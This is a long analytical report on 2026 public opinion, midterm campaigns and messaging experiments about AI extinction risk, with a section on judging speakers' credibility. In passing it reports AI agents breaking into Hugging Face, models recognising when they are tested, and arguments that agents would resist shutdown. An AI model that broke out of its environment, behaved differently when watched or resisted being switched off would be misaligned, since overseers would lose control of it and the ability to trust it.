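A voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. In the exit polls, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a major factor, yet the subject ranked last in several of NBC's polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. Campaigners who quote only the exit polls overstate how much voters care, and sceptics who quote only the figure of under 1% understate it. AI would score zero on a question about the most important issue even if every voter ranked it second.

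The July question is probably the best guide to salience, but it is also the oldest. AI received far more news coverage afterwards, and nobody seems to have repeated the question in the autumn. Gallup, Siena and NBC combined AI with data centres, so the share of voters who considered extinction in particular a leading concern must have been smaller than any of these results.

### What people want done

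Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. When Public First gave Politico's American respondents a choice of two views, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% preferred to continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Across the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%.

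When Quinnipiac offered Americans four options, including a middle course, 47% chose slowing down and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on would apparently accept a slowdown instead. CBS also found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. That doesn't necessarily mean they would oppose Sanders's bill, which would ban superintelligence but leave alone most of the AI that people use today.

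Milder measures get broad support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In ABC's poll, two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans. But almost nobody opposes "guardrails", and the word could mean either a voluntary accord or a licensing system with prison sentences.

Polls are more informative when the question includes a reason against regulation. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour and 9% against. This is an easy test, because slower development is hardly a drawback to people who think AI is already developing too fast, and 64% told AP-NORC that it was.

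The race with China is the argument politicians use. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to keep the United States ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety while 23% chose staying ahead. But most people in the CBS poll thought the country needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China. Nearly half of Trump's voters told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

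Many Americans evidently want both safety and the lead in AI, and put safety first when a pollster makes them choose. A politician can avoid that choice by promising both. None of these questions mentioned a personal loss, such as a smaller pension or a medical treatment delayed by five years. Support for regulation looks broad and holds up fairly well when a question includes a sentence about China, but months of advertising against regulation would be a much harder test.

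### How far the parties differ

For several years AI divided Americans by party much less than climate change or guns did. In September 2026 a CBS poll still found that views of AI did not closely follow partisanship, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. Other polls from the same weeks show a clear partisan gap on some questions and none on others.

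The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) broke down Politico's results by 2024 vote. Among both Trump and Kamala Harris voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters chose the next answer, a "significant" risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, reported a much wider gap on whether AI's risks were "very serious".

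| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a moderate risk that it will (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI very important to their vote (Pew) | 54% | 34% | 20 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community (ABC) | 81% | 58% | 23 |
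| AI's risks are very serious (*Economist*/YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The Politico figures compare Harris voters with Trump voters, and Pew's compare people who supported each party's candidates for Congress. On the whole, the two parties' voters lean the same way but differ in how strongly they feel. The gap is small on questions where mildly worried Republicans can agree, and wide when only very worried people are counted.

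Democrats rated AI 20 points higher than Republicans did in Pew's poll, but part of that gap reflects Democrats' higher ratings of issues in general. They rated 12 of the 16 issues higher, probably because the party out of power had more to complain about. Their ratings averaged about 13 points higher across all 16, so the gap on AI is only moderately larger than average. AI ranked ninth among Democratic voters' issues and 12th among Republican voters'.

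The best reason to expect more division comes from a question YouGov has asked repeatedly about AI ending humanity. In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried about this than liberals. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives. Conservatives' views had barely changed, so Trump's posts about a hoax do not seem to have made many of them less worried. But the posts may have kept other conservatives from becoming worried, since the same news reached everybody and only liberals became more worried.

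Trump's influence is easier to see inside his own party. In ABC's October poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. About half of Americans (49%) trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats and 19% the Republicans. The two parties had been roughly level in April.

### The November midterms

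AI entered the midterm campaign mainly through data centres. A year before the vote, few Americans were talking about them, according to CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026). By October, 61% of voters told Pew they disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked such leaders, 14% liked them and 42% did not care.

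Candidates of both parties adjusted to this. In the race for governor of Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton called for a conditional moratorium on data centres. Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised to halt approvals of new projects on his first day. In Texas, the Republican governor Greg Abbott paused environmental permits for data centres while Trump was telling the country that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse them.

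*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) credits the issue with helping several Democrats unseat Republicans, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise says that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Voters also approved restrictions on data centres in 43 cities. The Cato Institute noted that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

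It is much less clear that AI changed the result. Cato noted that voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to favour Democrats, but many of them would have voted that way anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) provides better evidence. Most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A few weeks earlier, nearly three-quarters of voters had told Quinnipiac that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Such answers are weak evidence of how people will vote, because the question leaves out everything else about the candidate.

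Two networks of political funds fought directly over AI policy. Public First (unrelated to Politico's pollster) draws money from Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, and spent more than $63 million on candidates who favoured stricter rules. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen and other investors who want light regulation, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that ten of Public First's 17 candidates and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 had won, with a couple of races still undecided.

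On those numbers the industry's side did better, but it had supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. In its most expensive general election effort, a linked fund spent heavily on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs (funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections) were defeated. That is hard to reconcile with 41 winners unless Stan's count leaves out the safe seats.

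In June, by contrast, Leading the Future had helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Campaign spending did not reliably win a candidate's loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

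Extinction itself played a small part in all this. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products risk human extinction. His speech was about wealth and power, and most candidates who mentioned extinction seem to have raised it in that context.

Politicians may respond to the election even if AI decided few votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear opposing voters on AI much more than they fear the industry's spending. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied in effect that this would not be enough, because a bill to regulate AI still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

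## Which messages change minds and which lead people to act

Most people who want limits on frontier AI fear something bigger than the harm from data centres, and they disagree about how to talk to people who don't yet share that fear. Some say bluntly that AI could kill everyone, some start with harm that people can already see, and some rely on cautious official reports. Experiments suggest that warning about extinction is a weak way to get the general public to act. They provide much less evidence on whether people who join a campaign over water or jobs will also support rules for frontier AI.

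### Three strategies

The blunt approach is associated with MIRI and two campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI. Soares defended it in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that speakers who sound embarrassed about the danger teach listeners to find it embarrassing. People who believe that AI may kill everyone also have an ethical reason to say so, since a campaign about something else would hide their real concern.

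ControlAI takes this message to legislators. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* reports the group's claim that more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties support its calls for stronger safeguards. That is a considerable number for a small group, but nobody knows how many would have given their support after a milder briefing.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with present harms. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but give three reasons why people may not respond to warnings about it:

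- People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly feels unrealistic.
- People engage most with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" extinction. That is a strong claim, and they concede that they inferred these barriers from research on other subjects, not from experiments on AI. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced opinion and policy. They explain its influence by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is the reason, people can respond to the threat of total destruction once they have seen a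 smaller version of it.

The third strategy uses measured, institutional language. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit, summarises the evidence and experts' disagreements but makes no policy recommendations, so officials who would never appear beside protesters can cite it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this kind of insider work with results including Biden's executive order and the expert staff of Britain's AI institute. But Trump later revoked the order, and few voters noticed. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has criticised such advocacy as "disconnected from broader public energy".

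Some insiders do not want a public movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht warned in 2025 that advocates who stir up widespread public concern cannot control what follows. An angry public might demand the wrong law, or one party might adopt the cause and the other reject it.

### Fear and hope

The best test of emotional tone comes from a master's dissertation that Johanna wrote at the University of Oxford before the 2024 American election. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

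| What participants were asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How high the existential risk from AI is, 1–7 | fear article raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Regulation by a federal agency, as for medicines | all three articles raised support, with no significant difference between them |
| A six-month pause on some AI development | fear article raised support most |
| Plans to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months | small increases after the fear and hope articles |

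The fear article made readers much more likely to call the risk extremely high. Nine percent of them did, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people instead of six, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect would probably have been larger if readers had found the fear article as credible as the others.

Support for AI regulation did not differ significantly among readers of the three articles. It was highest among those who read the hope article, but with about 300 people in each group, a difference would have to be roughly seven or eight percentage points to be statistically significant, so hope may have a modest advantage or none. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Johanna shared her results, misreported this as a finding that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation".

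Participants supported regulation more when they thought it would work, which seems to have helped the hope article. Fear also increased support. Even so, frightening people and then offering a solution may not be the best approach, since the mixed article did roughly that and did not outperform the others.

Johanna tested only one article for each tone, so, as a commenter on the forum pointed out, some other difference between the texts could explain the results. She urged caution too, writing that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She measured opinions and intentions but did not check whether anyone later read about AI risk or raised it with a friend.

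In March 2026 Soares spoke at the Harvard Book Store about his and Yudkowsky's book. According to the newsletter essay *the wrong apocalypse*, the median attendee's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was in the 40% to 60% range before the talk and 70% after it. Afterwards, 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The talk may well have raised people's estimates, but there was no control group, and people who disliked it may have left without filling in a second form. Most of the audience were already worried, so their response is a poor guide to how well the argument works on people who would never attend.

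### Eighteen messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their own advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores zero.

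Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, whose results varied least across wordings. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could change its result. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged about zero. Different writers might also have produced better or worse messages about extinction.

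Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception could matter to a protest movement, which may need students more than it needs the average adult.

The bigger difficulty is that a forced ranking must put some message last, even if all 18 worked well or none did. There was no control group, so the results cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing or neither. Participants were also judging which messages would move them, and people are not always right about that.

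The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own employment with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone could choose a message about jobs as the most compelling and then respond by taking a course instead of writing to Congress.

### The British trial and its index

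In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. The arguments covered topics including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. According to the lab's own article in Truthout, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses, which people mention most when unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction came last. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some behaviour as well as intentions.

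In an online summary of the trial, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The environmental argument worked seven times as well as the one about extinction only if zero on the index means no effect.

The table shows two invented sets of petition results, either of which would produce those four scores. In the first, an index score of zero means that 22% of people signed, perhaps because that many would sign without reading anything. In the second, it means that nobody signed.

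| Argument | Index score | Signed, if zero means 22% | Signed, if zero means nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 29% | 49% |
| Job losses | 58 | 26% | 28% |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 25% | 19% |
| Human extinction | 14 | 23% | 7% |

In the first case, the choice of argument hardly matters. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each, and a gap between 29% and 23% would not quite be statistically significant. In the second case, a campaign that led with extinction would lose most of its potential supporters. An index of this kind gives the order of the arguments and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. A campaigner needs the underlying percentages to tell whether the differences are large, and also a control group to tell whether reading about extinction put anyone off.

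The ranking deserves some weight, since extinction came last in two countries with two different methods. But both organisations had reasons to welcome their results. Trippenbach and colleagues were testing a strategy they advocate. Social Change Lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, according to its funding proposal on Manifund. In its article, Social Change Lab urges climate organisers and their funders to campaign against data centres. Even with preregistration, the text about extinction may have been less well written than the text about water.

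Messages about jobs did much better in the American test than in the British one. The countries and questions differed, which may explain the gap, but Trippenbach's focus groups suggest another explanation. People may find job losses compelling without seeing them as a reason to campaign. The American test had no environmental theme, so it neither supports nor contradicts the main British finding.

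Social Change Lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel angry, so an existing dislike of technology companies may have led some people both to feel angry while reading and to sign the petition. It still makes sense that anger would matter, because people get angry when they have someone to blame, and a company that drains a town's water supply is easy to blame.

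A warning about extinction can also blame someone. Coxon's resignation statement and Ossoff's victory speech both gave people someone to be angry with. A trial could compare a warning like that with an impersonal one about superintelligent machines. If the effect depends on anger, the two might get very different results.

### Why people can believe a warning and do nothing

A message persuades if it changes what people think, and mobilises if it gets them to do something. In the Oxford experiment, the fear article clearly affected how dangerous people thought AI was, but it had only a small effect on whether they planned to read or talk about it, and both are much easier than going to a protest. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also changed beliefs, but nobody asked those participants to act.

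People who accept that a danger is real may still think that it is far away, that somebody else is dealing with it or that nothing they do will help. A dispute over a data centre removes many of these obstacles. Truthout points out that each data centre involves a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and elected officials who can say no. Residents of Seattle sent more than 96,000 emails to their city council, which then adopted a moratorium. No council votes on whether to train a superintelligence, so residents who fear extinction have no obvious official to contact.

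Suppose a warning about extinction convinces 300 people in a hypothetical town of 1,000, and 2% of them, or six people, go to a meeting. An argument about water convinces only 100, but 10% of them, or ten people, go. A pollster would report that the first message worked three times as well, even though the second brought more people to the meeting.

Campaigners who focus on present harms often cite turnout to make this point. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts 300 people at an extinction march with the hundreds of thousands organising against data centres. But that march, held in London in February 2026, was only partly about extinction. PauseAI ran it jointly with Pull the Plug, a newer British group with broader concerns, and the marchers had come over safety, ethics, work, democracy and art, according to Transformer's *‘Scream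 if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI alone had attracted only a few dozen people the previous summer. The far larger turnout for the broader event supports the case for combining issues, though public concern about AI had also grown in the meantime.

Experiments that measure average willingness to act can miss rare but strong responses, which favours critics of the blunt strategy. Suppose a warning about extinction leaves almost everyone unmoved but makes one reader in 1,000 give up every weekend to campaign. A sample of 315 participants would probably include no such person. Movements often depend on a few people like that, and many of those who now work on AI safety joined because of warnings about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of themselves and the people they work with, and infer that people in the field are unusual. They are probably right, but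 a campaign may need such people at the start, before it needs the wider public.

ControlAI needs legislators to support a statement or a bill rather than join a march, and they can do that at work. None of these trials tested messages on politicians, so they are weak evidence against ControlAI's approach, even if its language would fail to get passers-by to sign a petition.

### Victims, definitions and messengers

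The way people describe the danger of extinction might be what makes it seem too abstract, which is the usual complaint from critics of extinction warnings. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an online experiment in which participants compared several short narratives about AI. The one they found most compelling had an identifiable victim, someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only fictional one; the others came from news reports.

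The experiment used stories written with a 2023 model, and a nerve agent attack is far smaller than human extinction. Even so, an imaginary future harm did better than real present ones, which suggests that people don't respond only to what is already happening. The post contrasts the nerve agent story with an old AI safety example of asking an AI to make an exact copy of a strawberry. Specialists can see why the request might end badly, but most readers can't picture anyone getting hurt.

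The easiest way to make loss of control vivid is to describe a machine that wakes up and hates people, but that image is inaccurate. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises organisations on how to explain social issues, has looked for ways to avoid it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the methods supplement to the institute's advice of May 2026, describes a survey that tested several definitions of AI. The two best definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them think of AI less as sentient or conscious. Overall, 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The institute then refined its most promising frames in six group discussions with 36 people.

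These definitions could help or hurt someone warning about loss of control. They clear up a real misunderstanding, since the argument that AI might resist correction doesn't require AI to be conscious. But a reader who learns that AI finds patterns in data may wonder how such a system could seize power. A definition that mentioned systems carrying out long tasks by themselves might be more useful for warning about loss of control. The institute's main concern is AI's effects on society, so its advice is best suited to campaigns about those effects.

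Who delivers a message about AI may matter less than what it says. The economist Abel Brodeur and his co-authors tested messages about AI's energy use in an online experiment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The messenger may matter more for a warning that an unreleased model might escape, because people can't check that as easily as an electricity bill and have to rely much more on whoever tells them.

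### Whether support won on other issues carries over

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure from campaigns about jobs and children will lead to testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments can then use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually formed one political agenda. They warn that this progress is not guaranteed and could stop at shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots.

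Data centres are probably the hardest case for this hope, because authorities can satisfy the objectors without touching AI itself. Truthout describes several examples:

- In the Netherlands, residents of Zeewolde and their allies defeated a 200-megawatt Meta data centre in 2022. The country then restricted sites above 70 megawatts to two locations.
- In Ireland, the electricity grid operator stopped connecting data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. The halt lapsed in December 2025.
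- In Uruguay, Google went ahead with a project after agreeing to make it smaller and not to use water for cooling.

These were victories for the people who lived nearby, but none of them restricts what an AI system may do or requires anyone to test it. A company can still train a dangerous model in an air-cooled data center. Opposition might slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer, but only if enough places refuse to host data centers, since a company that loses in one country can build in another.

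Child safety is a better case. Britain passed its Online Safety Act largely to protect children and later extended it to AI chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts that a petition to repeal the Act gathered over half a million signatures, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. The post attributes the rejection to public support for child safety across parties. Expanding a regulator that can already demand a company's safety records is easier than creating a new one.

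But the tests would not carry over. A tester can imitate a distressed teenager to find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Testing whether a model will break out of its environment requires access before release, computing power and people who understand hacking. Legislators would have to add those requirements deliberately. The post concedes that its least proven claim is that the two kinds of regulation overlap.

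Trippenbach and colleagues also describe mobilising people around everyday harms as necessary. Recent American laws are evidence against that. Their post lists frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois passed its law almost unanimously and was the first state to require annual third-party audits. Social Change Lab noted in its funding proposal that there were no mass demonstrations demanding AI accountability, so insiders and legislators evidently achieved something without them. Public concern may still have helped, since California passed its frontier law in the same session as a law on companion chatbots. A rule that companies strongly dislike, such as a limit on how fast they may develop AI, would probably meet much more resistance than transparency requirements did.

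A movement that recruits people on one issue cannot assume they will follow it to another. One reader commented below the post that extinction risk was massively overblown. The reader would join a movement about AI's visible harms but not one focused only on extinction, which they thought would help AI companies with their marketing. Such a person might well support independent audits but could feel deceived if the movement later asked for a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners can reduce that risk by telling recruits from the start what rules they want and why.

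The British petition is slight evidence of carry-over, since it asked for AI regulation and not just for fewer data centres. People who signed after reading about water use were willing to support something broader than a fix for that problem. That still falls short of supporting limits on frontier models, and signing a petition takes little effort. A direct test would ask people who had signed a data-centre petition to sign another some months later, about testing frontier models, and compare them with people who had never signed the first. The November elections can't replace such a test, because Ansari's call for a ban on superintelligence the next day could have been a response to September's warnings as much as to the vote.

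### Whether tests from before summer 2026 still hold

The Oxford, American and British experiments all took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people cannot relate to an AI takeover because nothing like it has happened. The break-in gave campaigners a real company, victim and date to cite, though it was not a takeover. It is unlikely to have changed people's wish to avoid thinking about death.

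Recruitment to protest groups suggests that the blunt message began to work better on at least some people. The *Guardian* reported that after the break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, then reached 681 in the week when Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, more than 13 times the rate before the break-in. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reposted the report, and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarised it. PauseAI had been using essentially the same message for three years, so the difference must have come from events, the attention they received or the fact that the warning came from inside Anthropic. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which gave worried people something to do.

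The numbers are still small. In many towns, more people attend a meeting about a data centre than volunteered for PauseAI in its best week. Most people who sign up for things online never turn up, so PauseAI's figure is better evidence of interest than of lasting commitment.

One recruit's story doesn't fit neatly into any of the three strategies. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, had never taken direct action before, but after a summer of alarm about catastrophic AI risks she joined Pull the Plug and helped disrupt a technology industry dinner. She said she wanted to show people they did not have to feel powerless. Yet the group's invitation to its 5 December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres and environmental damage and does not mention extinction. Fear of catastrophe can evidently bring someone into a group that campaigns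 publicly on other issues.

Combining the messages may therefore work better than choosing between them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which draws on focus groups in July and August, recommends discussing present problems first, then the Hugging Face break-in, then future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to establish how well this sequence works, but it lets people hear about familiar problems and a real event before they have to imagine something much worse.

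News affected the earlier tests as well. The American one took place about two months after heavy coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with an AI, which may have helped the messages about children. In the British trial, anger about child safety surged in people's written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, Musk's chatbot, peaked. Rankings that respond to the news within a week could easily have changed after a summer of news about escaped agents. Someone could test this fairly cheaply by showing the same 18 American messages to a new sample, adding a group that reads nothing, and giving everyone a real petition to sign.

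## When doubts about the speaker count against the claim

Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI far more volunteers than the Hugging Face break-in had, although he reported no new incident and made an argument that campaigners had made for years. He mainly added his standing as someone who had trained AI models and had just quit the job. Many people who disbelieved him also gave reasons about him or his former employers. The speaker's identity can be a good reason to believe or doubt only some kinds of claim, and it usually counts for less than either side would like.

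### Arguments and testimony

Textbooks list the attack on a speaker, or ad hominem argument, as a fallacy, and it is one when the speaker has offered reasons that anybody can examine. The argument that an AI agent would have reasons to avoid being switched off is equally good or bad whether Yudkowsky or an Nvidia salesman makes it. A critic has to show where the reasoning fails, for example by arguing that engineers can train agents to accept being switched off.

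Often a reader cannot check a claim independently of the speaker. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said that today's models know when they are being tested, and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". An outsider can read published tests but cannot see how an unreleased model behaves from day to day, so Coxon's honesty and competence become part of the evidence. Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, notes that a doctor is more likely than an accountant to give sound medical advice, so it is reasonable to start by trusting the doctor more. But the doctor may still be wrong, and the patient should revise that first guess as better information comes in.

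Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that traditional ways of evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source, whereas an approach based on probability can include it. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, applied that approach to the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it. In three experiments, people's judgements of such arguments varied with the factors that matter in a probability calculation, so they were not simply falling for a trick. By the same reasoning, if someone who warns about AI has ties to effective altruism, or to any other movement that Gebru and Torres criticise, those ties matter only as far as belonging to the movement makes people wrong about AI.

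An article can combine the two kinds of argument. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings a form of hype, but he also argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He writes that when researchers speak of its "goals", they are describing regularities in its output, and that they are wrong to treat those regularities as causes that could produce further goals. This argument could be right whatever AI executives' motives are, and the charge of hype does not support it. Readers who agree with Seymour about the executives still have to decide whether a system without goals in his sense can do what OpenAI's agents did in July.

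### A motive in numbers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a speaker warn about it. To update, the listener multiplies these odds by the probability that the speaker would warn if the danger were real, divided by the probability that the speaker would warn if it were not (the speaker's false-alarm probability).

An executive who gains from warning might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 19, and the listener's belief rises to about 7%. For a speaker with nothing to gain, the false-alarm probability might be only 0.1. The ratio is then 9, the odds become 9 to 19, and belief rises to about 32%. All these inputs are invented, but the same calculation works for someone who says there is no danger:

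| Speaker | Probability of saying it if the danger is real | Probability of saying it if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns and has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% |
| Warns and gains from it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Reassures and gains from it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.4% |
| Reassures and has nothing to gain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6% |

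The executive's motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the listener should still end up slightly more worried than before. At worst, the executive would have given the warning whether or not it was true, and the listener's estimate stays at 5%.

A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is less likely to give it when the danger is real. A cynic could argue that a company with a truly dangerous product might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, and talk freely only about dangers it considers imaginary. If the company had a 0.3 probability of warning about a real danger and 0.6 about an imaginary one, a warning would lower belief in the danger from about 5% to 2.6%. But in 2026 the AI companies reported real break-ins by their own models, which fits that theory badly.

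False alarms can come from honest mistakes as well as greed, so proof that a speaker is sincere does not rule them out. If a researcher with no financial motive had a false-alarm probability of 0.3 because everyone around them shared the same mistaken belief, their warning would raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 5% to 14%, not to 32%.

Several warnings can add up even if each is weak. Nine independent speakers, each as compromised as the executive in the example, would together raise belief from 5% to 67%. But real speakers may not be independent. Zeteo collected nine such warnings within about three days of Coxon's resignation, mostly from people at three companies who were replying to him or to each other. Colleagues who read the same internal results and talk to each other regularly are closer to one witness than to nine.

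### Interests on the sceptical side

People who reassure the public often have interests too. Huang sells chips, and a slowdown would leave some of them unsold. Sacks, who has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' hostility to AI, had recently launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Trump has staked part of his economic record on the industry. By the calculation above, reassurance from any of them should lower a listener's estimate of the risk only a little. A listener who dismisses Amodei because he has shares to sell ought to treat Huang the same way.

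The tobacco industry is a well-known precedent for distrusting a seller's reassurance. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts that in December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. AlgorithmWatch says that other industries copied them, and that experts for Meta and YouTube recently used the same defence in court against claims that their products were addictive. The tobacco companies' reassurance was almost no evidence that cigarettes were safe, because they would have given it whether or not cigarettes killed people. Even so, doctors had to study smokers to establish the danger, because distrust of the companies could not prove it.

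The safety side also has money at stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. A campaigner whose salary depends on such donors has a reason to keep finding danger.

Other speakers have less at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor sell no models or chips, and they published a list of their own mistakes after the Hugging Face break-in. This makes them more credible sceptics than anyone with a chip business, just as Bengio is more credible than Amodei on the other side.

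### Whether the executives' warnings are marketing

Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argues that companies valued so highly have to be selling very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend them to, so showing that the speakers are sincere would not refute his argument. He also accepts that the risks may be real, so his argument is no reason to think they are small.

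Serazio's research on advertising slightly weakens his case. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. Companies evidently prefer to present AI as useful and friendly in their commercials, though a story about limitless power may appeal more to investors.

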